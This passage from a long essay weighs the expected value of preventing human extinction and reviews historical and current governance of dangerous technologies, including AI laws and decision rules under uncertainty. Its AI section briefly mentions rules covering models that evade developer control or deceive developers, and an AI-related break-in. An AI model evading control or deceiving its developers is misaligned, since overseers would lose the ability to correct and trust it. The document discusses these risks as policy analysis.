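In EA Forum comments on *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Toby Ord agreed that a high risk in later centuries greatly lowers the value of prevention now, and he had made much the same point in *The Precipice*. But he denied that Bostrom or Millett and Snyder-Beattie had made a mistake, because the expected value of prevention can still be very large if there is even a small chance that the risk falls and stays low.

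Suppose there is a 99% chance that extinction risk is 20% a century for ever, and a 1% chance that it is 0.01% a century for ever. Surviving this century then brings an average of about 105 centuries (0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 10,000). Averaging the two risks first gives 19.8% a century, which implies that survival brings only about five centuries. A model with a single constant risk leaves out the unlikely safe case, which accounts for almost all the value.

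Ord cites the nautilus, a sea creature whose lineage has survived for about 500 million years. If humanity had a 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long, that alone would add 1.25 million years to its expected future, which is more than Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed. However, the nautilus is weak evidence about humanity's prospects. It shows that a lineage can survive natural hazards for a very long time, but humans could also be wiped out by technology they build.

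Ord also suggests that a one in a million chance of such lasting safety would be enough for Bostrom's argument. On Bostrom's figures, however, a chance that small would reduce the value of a 10⁻⁸ cut in risk from 100 million lives to 100, only twice its value at a constant risk of 20%. A 1% chance would make the cut worth a million lives. Ord thinks the real chance is much higher than one in a million, and his reply works only if he is right about that or if the future is much larger than Bostrom's figures assume.

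The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, makes the argument with less extreme probabilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a state of near-zero risk is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity would reach it after avoiding a given catastrophe. Prevention is then 100 times less valuable than if safety were certain. But if the future could hold 10⁵² people, another of Bostrom's estimates, prevention is still enormously valuable after dividing by 100.

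The cost-effectiveness of the biosecurity proposal depends on how long the safe future would last. With a 1% chance of a safe future that lasts a million years, the cost per life-year is $12.50 to $500 in the survey model and still far more than $100 in the two historical models. With a 1% chance of Bostrom's billion years, the costs return to the original figures. Thorstad's corrections therefore weaken the case for prevention much more if the estimated future is modest than if it is enormous. He has shown that prevention is worth millions of lives only if lasting safety has a reasonable chance, but he has not shown that this chance is small.

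The same reasoning applies to population. Ord accepts that estimates should include cases of permanent decline, but thinks these cases would not change the expected value much. Even a 10% chance of a population of ten billion lasting a million years comes to 10¹³ expected lives, 400 times as many as in the projection of decline.

Ord acknowledges a drawback of this defence, which is that most of the expected value now comes from the extreme end of the range, where humanity survives for an exceptionally long time. Nobody has evidence that can distinguish a 1% chance of such a future from a 0.001% chance, yet the value of prevention differs a thousandfold between them. Thorstad adds that if earlier calculations left out three important factors, current ones may be leaving out others.

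### Moral objections

So far we have counted a life that never begins as a loss, just like a life cut short. Many people reject this because they think failing to create someone harms nobody, since nobody exists to miss out. On their view, parents who decide against another child have not wronged the child they might have had, even if that child would have been happy.

The view that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse is hard to turn into a consistent rule. Suppose a couple could have a child with a good life or, by waiting a year, a different child with a better one. If adding either child leaves the world exactly as good as having no child, the two choices must be equally good, yet waiting seems better. Defenders can reply that having a child and not having one are not comparable. They also have to explain why it seems wrong to create someone whose life would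 contain only suffering. But if additional happy lives always make the world better, a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose members all flourish.

Views of this kind also differ about which people count. Some include only people alive now. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* describes others that include anyone who will exist whatever we decide. By this standard, a bomb with a thousand-year timer harms its victims even though none of them has been born yet. If humanity dies out in 100 years, these views count the harm to everyone alive at the time, but not the loss of the descendants those people would have had.

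Protecting people alive today can justify efforts to prevent extinction even if future generations count for little, but the probability of extinction then has to be higher. Millett and Snyder-Beattie repeated their calculation with future benefits discounted at 5% a year, which removes almost all the weight of distant generations. Using the survey probabilities, they estimated a cost of $1,300 to $52,000 per life-year, which is still reasonable by the standards of rich countries' health services. Using their two historical models, they estimated $190,000 to $16 million per life-year.

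Other critics accept that future lives matter but deny that tiny probabilities of vast value should dominate a decision. A one in ten billion chance of making 10¹⁷ future lives possible has ten times the expected value of saving a million people for certain. But someone who chose the gamble over saving them would let a million people die and almost certainly achieve nothing. Philosophers call the willingness to take such gambles fanaticism, and some propose ignoring probabilities below a certain threshold.

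Any threshold for ignoring small probabilities causes problems. If a thousand cities each face a separate one-in-a-million danger, each could ignore its own, although the chance that at least one is struck is about 1 in 1,000. Rejecting fanaticism also means refusing some trades that seem sensible, such as accepting a 1% relative reduction in the chance of success when the number of lives at stake becomes a thousand times larger. Someone who starts with certain success and makes that trade 2,000 times in a row ends up with a chance of about two in a billion.

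This objection is serious for Bostrom's 10⁻⁸. It also somewhat weakens Ord's reply, because a programme that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, followed by a 1% chance of lasting safety, has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of securing the long future. It does little to weaken the case that counts only people now alive. Shulman and Thornley assume a risk reduction of 1 in 1,000, and people often buy insurance against dangers with that probability.

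Other critics hold that duties to people in the present come first. Some discount future welfare simply because it is in the future. At 1% a year, a life 1,000 years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today. Many philosophers find it hard to see why a death should matter less because of its date, but people might still reasonably care more about their contemporaries, as parents do about their own children. Neither view undermines the case for preventing extinction to protect people alive today.

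Someone who thinks a government has duties to particular people, such as compensating the victims of past injustice or helping its poorest citizens, may put those duties before a programme that protects everyone now alive. People who argue for prevention only for the sake of the present generation must also weigh it against these duties, and they cannot count trillions of future people in its favour.

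A related objection concerns the means of preventing extinction. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction*, finds moral problems with various preventive measures, partly because they impose risks on people, whereas some ways of preventing personal disasters such as illness create little risk. This objection could count against a measure even if it protected only people alive today. It is much weaker against the programme that Millett and Snyder-Beattie priced, because better health systems would treat ordinary illness whether or not an engineered pandemic occurred.

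## Showing that governance would reduce the risk

The fifth premise is that governance can lower the risk. Estimates of what prevention is worth assume that it can. Shulman and Thornley, for example, assume a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. The best test of such assumptions is the record of past attempts to control dangerous technologies.

### Why protection may fall short

The Future of Humanity Institute's brief explains why markets and governments would do too little without a deliberate policy. A lower risk of global catastrophe is a global public good, so everyone benefits whether or not they contributed. As with asteroid defence, each country has an incentive to let others pay, and a single country that ignores the rules can put everyone at risk.

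Governments must also agree on how serious the danger of a global catastrophe is before they share the cost of protecting against it, and they have no precedent to settle the argument. In an ordinary market, by contrast, a few speculators who worry about an unusual danger can move prices even if nobody else has thought about it.

Safety regulation imposes costs on a few companies and spreads its benefits across billions of people. The companies have good reason to lobby against it, while the people who each become very slightly safer hardly notice, especially if the regulation works and no catastrophe happens. Many of those who would benefit are too young to vote or not yet born, so politicians who face an election every few years have less incentive to act for them.

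British experience fits this account. *Three lines of defence*, Ord's evidence to Parliament, cites research which found that preparation increases after a disaster and then fades. Before COVID-19, the National Risk Register said that an emerging infectious disease could cause up to 100 deaths. Britain had planned for influenza, whereas countries that had suffered outbreaks of SARS, another coronavirus, had better plans. Ord proposed eight small risk units in government departments, a senior adviser to supervise them and an independent institute to audit them, at a total cost of £8.26 million a year. At £2 million a life, roughly the figure British officials use, the plan would pay for itself by saving just over four lives a year, equivalent to lowering each Briton's annual risk of death by about 1 in 16 million. The low price makes the plan easy to defend, but it does not show that the new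 offices would lower the risk at all.

The brief's reasons have the same limit. They explain why there may be too little protection, but not why a government would provide it well. The politicians who neglect future people would also write the rules, and industries with enough influence to block a regulation can often shape it.

One of the brief's remedies is for research institutes in dangerous fields to insure against catastrophic accidents, so that the premium makes risky work more expensive. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, points out that no insurer could pay out after human extinction. Compulsory insurance could still discourage work that might kill thousands. For larger disasters, the premium would reflect the insurer's maximum loss, which is far less than the harm.

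### Asilomar and a danger that was not there

In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing monkey virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. They planned to put the result into *E. coli*, but Berg dropped the experiment after another scientist objected that it might infect people. In July 1974 he led a call for a voluntary pause on several kinds of work with recombinant DNA, meaning DNA joined from different organisms. The following February about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on guidelines that required stricter laboratory precautions for experiments they judged more dangerous. They put off the most dangerous experiments.

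*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) finds that scientists everywhere kept to the pause, although some disagreed with it. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds much American medical research, made the guidelines a condition of funding, and companies followed them voluntarily. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) reports that the European Molecular Biology Organization also played a major part in the guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic.

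The Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA deserves little credit for the fact that nobody caught cancer from a modified gut bacterium, because the dangers turned out to be almost non-existent. Even so, a scientist who thought the danger unlikely could reasonably have wanted a pause until more was known.

Grace considers whether the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. They would have helped somewhat, though the weakened strain of *E. coli* that researchers developed as a safer host was hardier than they believed. But a precaution that would be excellent against an ordinary hazard can be almost worthless against an extinction risk. Grace imagines an organism that escapes from laboratories about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance of escape. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the precautions halve the problem, but if it destroys civilisation,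 they delay the catastrophe by only about a month. To give a 90% chance of a century without an escape, they would have to cut the rate more than 11,000-fold.

The conference was also an unusually easy case for self-regulation. A few eminent scientists led it, most of the laboratories depended on public money, and the pause lasted only months. Sundaram notes that only one bioethicist attended and that the agenda left out biological warfare and gene therapy. The scientists wanted to get back to their experiments and avoid outside regulation, so Grace thinks it is unclear whether they would have stopped a large part of their field if the evidence had looked worse.

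### Two treaties on weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons, came into force a month after Asilomar. In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, an editorial for the fiftieth anniversary of both, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) report 188 member states and no documented case since 1975 of one state attacking another with a biological agent. They conclude that the convention has kept people safe from biological warfare.

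Their editorial doesn't mention the Soviet Union, which helped sponsor the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and produced anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992. The convention has no inspection system that might have exposed the programme earlier.

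The absence of attacks has other possible explanations. The United States gave up its own biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, partly because its leaders thought nuclear weapons made them unnecessary. Germs also act slowly and can infect the attacker's own troops. The convention helped make these weapons disreputable, and no government now admits to having them. But an engineered pathogen could cause a pandemic by escaping from a secret laboratory, and the convention did not stop the Soviet Union from running such a laboratory or prevent a pathogen from escaping from it.

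The record on nuclear weapons is better. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the treaty in 1991.

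American alliances, as well as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. South Korea and Taiwan gave up weapons programmes in the 1970s and 1980s under pressure from the United States, on which they relied for protection. Cheating was possible even with inspections. Iraq hid a weapons programme until its defeat in 1991, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Nuclear inspectors could look for large uranium and plutonium plants, an advantage that inspectors would lack with pathogens.

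The Non-Proliferation Treaty limited the number of countries with nuclear weapons, but it did not limit the number of weapons. The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, 16 years after the treaty came into force. If nuclear weapons were to cause extinction through a nuclear winter, the size of the largest arsenals may matter more than the number of small ones.

### The ozone layer

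The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most convincing success of the group. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Every country eventually ratified the treaty, and CFC production largely stopped.

Researchers can estimate what the treaty prevented because they understand the chemistry. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulates a world in which nobody regulated these chemicals and production grew by 3% a year. That world loses 17% of its ozone by 2020, compared with 1980, and 67% by 2065. Over the tropics, ozone in the lower stratosphere holds steady until about 2053, then collapses to almost nothing within five years. Sunburn-causing radiation in the northern summer more than doubles by 2060.

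This comparison somewhat overstates the treaty's effect. In the simulation, production grows by 3% a year, or roughly tenfold between the treaty and 2065, and nobody reacts as the damage mounts. In reality, some governments had acted even before the treaty. The United States, for example, banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Even so, a treaty that brought in every country was probably much more effective than separate national bans would have been.

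The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to whether the treaty is working. The Antarctic hole of 2025 was the fifth smallest since 1992, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade because of an unusually strong ring of polar winds, as ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reported. A NASA scientist told ABC Audio that the 2026 hole, at 10.5 million square miles, would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at their peak level of 2000. The long-term evidence for the treaty is the fall in these chemicals over Antarctica, by about a third since 2000 relative to the level before the hole appeared.

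The WMO expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic. The rules still have gaps. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research finding that emissions from chemicals used to make other products, along with space debris, could delay recovery by up to a decade.

Governments had advantages in protecting the ozone layer that they would lack with an extinction risk. Scientists had measured the damage before most of the rules took effect, a small number of companies made the chemicals, and substitutes were available. Countries could also tighten the treaty as evidence came in, because a thinning ozone layer gives decades of warning.

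### Pausing dangerous biology

Governments and scientists have had to act on research into dangerous organisms before any comparable harm occurred. In 2011 Dutch and American laboratories announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such experiments for about a year from January 2012. The 2014 brief used the Dutch work as its example of research in need of regulation. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It ended that pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review, which examined only a few projects. In May 2025 President Trump again halted funding for dangerous experiments of this kind and ordered a new policy within 120 days, a deadline the administration missed.

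These pauses stopped some experiments, but their effect on the risk was probably small. On Gryphon Scientific's estimates for American laboratory accidents, a three-year pause that removed half of the danger would have lowered the chance of a pandemic by 0.003 to 0.15 percentage points. A reduction at the upper end would have been worth a great deal of money, but nobody could have observed it. The American pauses also applied only to federal funding, so they could not stop private or foreign laboratories.

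The response to mirror life has come earlier, since nobody can yet build a mirror bacterium. Adamala stopped working towards one, and scientists have met several times since their 2024 warning, including in Paris in June 2025, to discuss where research should stop. Researchers and companies give up relatively little by holding back while few laboratories have the skills and no company sells a product that depends on the whole organism. It is too early to credit this effort with reducing the risk. The scientists originally forecast that nobody would build a mirror bacterium before 2034, so if nobody has done so by then, that alone would not show that the effort had worked.

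### Why a quiet record proves little

A disaster that is unlikely in any one year will usually not happen that year, with or without a policy. Suppose the annual risk is 1% without a policy and 0.5% with one that works, and we initially think the policy is equally likely to work or to do nothing. The chance of 50 years without a disaster is 78% if the policy works and 61% if it does not. After those 50 years, our confidence that it works should rise from 50% to only about 56%. If the risks are ten times smaller, it should rise to less than 51%.

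The same calculation gives critics reason to be cautious about calling a rule unnecessary because nothing happened. Other evidence can help, such as whether people obeyed the rule and whether the hazard shrank. On ozone, people obeyed the rules and the hazard shrank. Scientists followed the Asilomar guidelines, but there was no hazard to reduce. The Soviet Union, where compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention mattered most, violated it, although no state is known to have attacked another with biological weapons in the past half-century.

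The cases show that scientists and governments sometimes stop dangerous work, and that a treaty can greatly reduce a physical hazard once researchers have measured it. None of them shows that governance has lowered the probability of extinction by any amount. Anyone who claims that a new policy would do so has to explain which step towards disaster it would block and why people would comply.

### What the AI rules require

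By late 2026, AI law reflected warnings about catastrophe. The European Union's AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which covers serious harm to public health, safety or society as a whole. A model falls into this class by default if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under the accompanying code of practice, the risks to assess include loss of control over AI, manipulation, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

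California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at the most capable AI models. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Extinction would kill about 160 million times as many people as the 50 in that definition. A legislator could vote for the law without believing that AI might kill everyone, though the dangers listed in the law include a model evading its developer's control.

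In September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported its contents in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The table distinguishes the measures requested in four of these texts from those that anyone can enforce.

| Text | What developers must or promise to do | Position in early October 2026 |
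|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the models against theft | Duties began in August 2025; the European Commission gained the power to impose fines in August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
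| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Registration begins in November 2026; the law takes effect in January 2027 |
| White House accord | Maintain internal controls, appoint an outside auditor, set up a board committee | Voluntary, with no legal means of enforcement |

Nobody can yet judge these rules by their results. The European Commission has had its powers for two months, and New York's law has not taken effect. In California, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing a model without safeguards that the company had promised in its framework. OpenAI denied this. The accusation was not enforcement, since only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, but because of the law, outsiders at least had a published promise to compare with the company's conduct.

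The wording also leaves gaps. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not have to be reported. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

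Some official statements of concern impose no duty on anyone. In its 2021 National AI Strategy, the UK government promised to take the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. Maas, Cooke and colleagues (2021) welcomed this commitment in *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*. But the government's September 2026 update on AI listed no bill on the most capable models.

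*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a survey of 24 American specialists, who were asked about 11 kinds of legal and policy measure in early 2025. The specialists were not very optimistic about any of the measures and became more sceptical over the three rounds of the survey. They considered voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising, and mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions the least.

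This ranking combines how desirable a measure is with how feasible it is for a government to introduce, so it is weak evidence about which measures would reduce the risk most. Voluntary standards, for example, are feasible partly because companies can leave them. The specialists also answered more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face. They predicted the politics fairly well. They considered comprehensive federal measures unlikely within five to ten years, and most American progress since then has come from states and voluntary promises.

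Most of these rules produce information, such as published safety frameworks and incident reports. This information lowers the risk of extinction only if someone who reads it can delay or stop a dangerous model, and does so in time.

### Speeding up protection first

Governments can also change the order in which technologies arrive, by speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones so that the protection is ready first. This is called differential technological development. The 2014 brief proposes several measures of this kind, including vaccines and antivirals that researchers could quickly adapt to new diseases, and early-warning systems for biological threats.

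Suppose a dangerous pathogen becomes possible 15 years before a good defence, and that each year in between carries a 2% chance of catastrophe. The risk over the whole gap is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or 26%. Bringing the defence forward by five years lowers it to 18%, as does delaying the pathogen by five years. Doing both lowers it to about 10%. Slowing all of biology by five years would postpone the danger but leave the gap at 15 years and the risk over that gap at 26%.

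Speeding up protection avoids some of the market failures that the brief describes. A country that develops a good vaccine can protect others without waiting for every government to sign a treaty, and no industry has to give up a product. But protective technologies are often hard to separate from dangerous ones. Researchers defended the bird flu experiments as a way to prepare for a pandemic. In AI, methods that make a system follow instructions more reliably also make it more useful, which can speed up the race to build stronger systems. The approach works best for technologies that are hard to misuse, such as better ventilation, protective masks and wastewater monitoring.

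### What governance can cost

Critics have long objected that precautions delay research. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that at an earlier Asilomar meeting, on tumour viruses, Francis Black of Yale warned that safety measures would mean fewer grants and slower progress against cancer. He told his colleagues that "it behooves us to accept some risk".

Regulation can cause many deaths by delaying useful technology. If a rule delays a treatment that would save 100,000 lives a year by six months, about 50,000 more people die. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the rule would be justified if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 160,000. That is a small reduction to expect from a single rule if the danger is real. But if the danger is imaginary, as it was with recombinant DNA, the rule causes those deaths without reducing the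 risk of extinction.

Dangerous work can also move to another country. In 1978 the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert took his team to Porton Down, a British military research centre, because he could not find a suitable US laboratory that met the strict rules for cloning the human insulin gene. The move at least kept the experiment in a secure building. If a company moves to a country with no rules, the global risk may stay the same or rise, and the country that regulated it loses its influence over the work.

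But regulation does not always drive work away. Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily banned some recombinant DNA research in the 1970s, then set up a local board to supervise it. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that such local rules around Boston made the commercial biotechnology industry possible there, and the area now has the world's densest cluster of these companies. This one case is limited evidence, because Boston also had Harvard and MIT, but it does show that an industry can grow under local regulation.

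Some controls reduce one danger by concentrating power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five countries as nuclear powers and requires its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. If only a few companies could obtain a licence to build advanced AI, they would be easier to inspect but would also have fewer rivals. Authorising only one project might prevent an accident but give its owner the decisive advantage that the brief warned about.

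In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom considers the most extreme measures, global government and close surveillance of individuals, as protection against inventions that could destroy civilisation. He describes a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officials intervene when it detects something suspicious. He estimates that this would cost less than 1% of the world's output. As Sundaram stresses, Bostrom does not claim that such a system would be desirable overall, and he describes many of its dangers.

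False accusations and the potential for political repression would be much larger drawbacks than the financial cost. Suppose 1,000 people in a population of eight billion are planning an attack, and the software detects 99% of them while wrongly flagging one innocent person in 1,000. It would flag 990 plotters and eight million innocent people, so about one suspect in 8,000 would be guilty. A government with these powers could also use them against its opponents, who would find it very hard to organise.

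Sundaram thinks there are more options than central control and leaving science alone. She would put more effort into changing how scientists train, what their funders demand and what their colleagues will tolerate. These methods restrict freedom far less than central control, and the pause in research before the Asilomar conference shows they can work when almost everyone in a small field agrees. They offer little protection against a terrorist, or against a government that runs its laboratories in secret.

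## Deciding when the probabilities are disputed

Informed people put the chance that a technology will cause extinction anywhere from far below 1% to above 10%, and governments have to set rules before anyone can show who is right. American agencies have relied on cost-benefit analysis since 1981, but Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) notes that decision science has no agreed method for uncertain catastrophes. There are several competing methods, and the easiest way to compare them is to apply them all to one decision.

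### An invented decision

This case and its numbers are invented. A company has developed engineered viruses that cure common infections. Over 20 years they would save 50 million lives, but one of them might mutate into a pathogen that kills all 8 billion people. The optimists among the experts put the chance of this over the 20 years at 0.01%, and the pessimists put it at 5%.

The government has three options. With no rule, anyone may make and sell the viruses. Under licensing, only inspected laboratories may make them, and health officials monitor patients for dangerous mutations. Licensing keeps 90% of the benefit and removes 90% of the risk. A ban, which we assume everyone obeys, removes all of the benefit and all of the risk.

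Counting only people alive today, the expected result of each option is the number of lives it saves minus its extinction risk times 8 billion. The table gives these results in millions of lives.

| Option | Lives saved | Extinction risk: optimists, pessimists | Result for optimists | Result for pessimists | Result for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50 | 0.01%, 5% | +49.2 | −350 | −150 |
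| Licensing | 45 | 0.001%, 0.5% | +44.9 | +5 | +25 |
| Ban | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Averaging the estimates

A government that wants the highest expected value and trusts both groups equally would average their estimates to get a risk of about 2.5%. It would then choose licensing, which saves an expected 25 million lives.

Almost all of that 2.5% comes from the pessimists. Licensing is slightly better than having no rule even if the pessimists get a weight of only 1.2% and the optimists get the rest. If the pessimists' weight is above about 12%, a ban is also better than having no rule. Taking the geometric mean of the odds, as Bates did for AI, gives a risk of 0.23%. At that risk, licensing is still the best option, but having no rule is better than a ban.

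The main fault of this method is that nobody can justify the weights. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls it essentially arbitrary to treat possibilities as equally likely just because we know nothing about their probabilities. Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If the pessimists said 50% instead of 5%, the average would rise to 25% and the government would choose a ban.

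The choice also depends on how great a loss we consider extinction to be. With the average estimate, a ban is better than licensing if we count extinction as a loss of more than about 18 billion lives. Anyone who gives even modest weight to future generations would count it as more than that.

Some economists and philosophers think that in cases like this there are no probabilities to average. They distinguish risk, where people can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, from Knightian uncertainty, where they know the outcomes but cannot assign probabilities. The economist Frank Knight set out this distinction in 1921. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, argues that the distinction is no use to policymakers, since even doing nothing implies a judgement about how likely disaster is. Sunstein answers that one could also work out probabilities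 from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but this doesn't mean the dogs know the odds.

In the invented case, both are partly right. A government that prefers licensing to the other two options has implicitly judged that the risk without a rule is between about 0.07% and 5.6%. It does not have to settle on a number within that range.

### Maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome

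Bostrom proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He was not proposing how governments should regulate.

In the invented case, a ban is the best option under Maxipok whichever experts are right, because only a ban reduces the risk to zero. If the optimists are right, choosing a ban over licensing gives up 45 million lives to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction.

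Following maxipok also means ignoring differences between the futures in which humanity survives. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would be authoritarian enough to make the whole future 5% less valuable. Someone following maxipok would choose the world government because it lowers the risk of extinction, even though it would reduce expected value from 0.99 to 0.95 if a good future is worth 1.

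The rule would be reasonable if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible, because then only the chance of avoiding the worthless ones would matter. One reason to expect this is that any fairly good civilisation might gradually discover what is right and act on it. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that a permanent dictator could learn what is right and not care, or deliberately avoid learning it. This objection comes from people who share Bostrom's concern for the distant future, including William MacAskill, who signed the 2014 brief and argues for a wider set of priorities in *Against Maxipok* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026).

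### Precaution and the worst case

The precautionary principle has many versions. Under most of them, governments should act firmly against an extreme threat even if nobody knows how likely it is. In the invented case, a strict version leads to a ban.

The principle fails when there is a catastrophic risk on both sides. Research on new pathogens, for example, might help stop the next pandemic but might also cause it. Phillips-Robins points out that a government cannot use the principle to decide whether to allow such research. Suppose the engineered viruses would also prevent a natural pandemic that has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. A ban would leave that risk in place, so strict precaution would rule out all three options. A government could still rank them by expected value, and licensing looks even better than before, because a ban would now result in 8 million expected deaths.

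Under maximin, which is more exact, the government chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. With no rule or with licensing, the worst outcome is that everyone dies. With a ban, it is the deaths of the 50 million people whom the viruses would have saved, so maximin also leads to a ban. But if a secret laboratory might defy the ban, the worst outcome is extinction under every option, and maximin offers no guidance.

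The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin suited only special circumstances, in which people have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain beyond a guaranteed minimum, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the other options. Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to defend a limited precautionary principle. In one of his examples, you choose between two gambles with unknown odds. In the first you either win $100 or get shot, and in the second you either win $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Most people would take the second, because the extra $50 is not worth the chance of being shot.

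In real disputes, the gains people would have to give up are usually much larger. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) called the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, though he found it attractive under some conditions. In his later article, he thinks it makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than another's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and following the rule does not impose extremely large losses. A regulator can often check these conditions without knowing any probabilities.

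The ban in the invented case fails Sunstein's test because it would result in 50 million deaths. The ban would pass if the viruses only cured acne. The case also involves what he calls bounded uncertainty, since the experts at least agree that the risk lies between 0.01% and 5%. Sunstein thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, even if the measures turn out to be excessive.

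Phillips-Robins objects to maximin with the example of a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a major safety problem that the trials missed. Maximin would require a regulator to reject the drug. This is a good objection to using maximin everywhere, but not to the limited version, because the regulator in the example knows the probability.

In practice, a society that faces many uncertain dangers and follows maximin may spend so much on removing one potential catastrophe that it has nothing left for serious harms that are 90% likely. Gardiner tries to avoid this by counting only realistic threats. But a government needs at least a rough idea of how probable threats are to decide which ones are realistic, and maximin is meant for cases where it has no such idea.

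### Limits borrowed from nuclear safety

A government can also set a fixed limit on the risk it will tolerate. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, operators must keep reducing the risk until reducing it further would cost far more than it is worth.

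On the pessimists' estimate, the yearly risk is about 1 in 390 with no rule and 1 in 4,000 with licensing. Both are intolerable, so the government would have to choose a ban. It would also have to choose a ban on the average estimate, because licensing would leave a risk of about 1 in 8,000. On the optimists' estimate, licensing reduces the risk to 1 in 2 million, which is broadly acceptable. Having no rule leaves it at 1 in 200,000, which may be tolerable because licensing would save an expected 720,000 lives but lose 5 million.

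The British limit is meant for individuals, such as people living near a power station. For each individual, a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 that everyone will die at once is the same as a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying alone, but it adds up to a 1% chance of extinction per century. A limit strict enough for extinction might rule out technologies that save far more lives than they put at risk. Phillips-Robins suggests that the right limit varies by hazard, and that setting it requires the same estimates as cost-benefit analysis. A fixed limit also doesn't settle which estimate is right.

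### Choosing an option that does well on every estimate

Robust choice means looking for an option that gives acceptable results on every credible estimate, even if it is not the best on any of them. In the invented case, that option is licensing. It is the best of the three options if the pessimists are right, and it saves about 4 million fewer lives than no rule if the optimists are right. Its largest possible shortfall from the best option is therefore about 4 million expected lives, compared with 49 million for a ban and 355 million for no rule.

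Sunstein recommends a similar test, called breakeven analysis. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it, even if nobody knows where in that range the benefits lie.

The weakness of robust choice is that someone has to decide which estimates are credible. If a third group put the risk at 50%, licensing would leave a 5% risk and an expected loss of 355 million lives, so it would no longer be robust. People also have to agree on what counts as acceptable. Someone who thinks no company should be allowed to expose humanity to a 0.5% chance of extinction would reject licensing, even though it saves lives on average.

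| Rule | Choice in the invented case |
|---|---|
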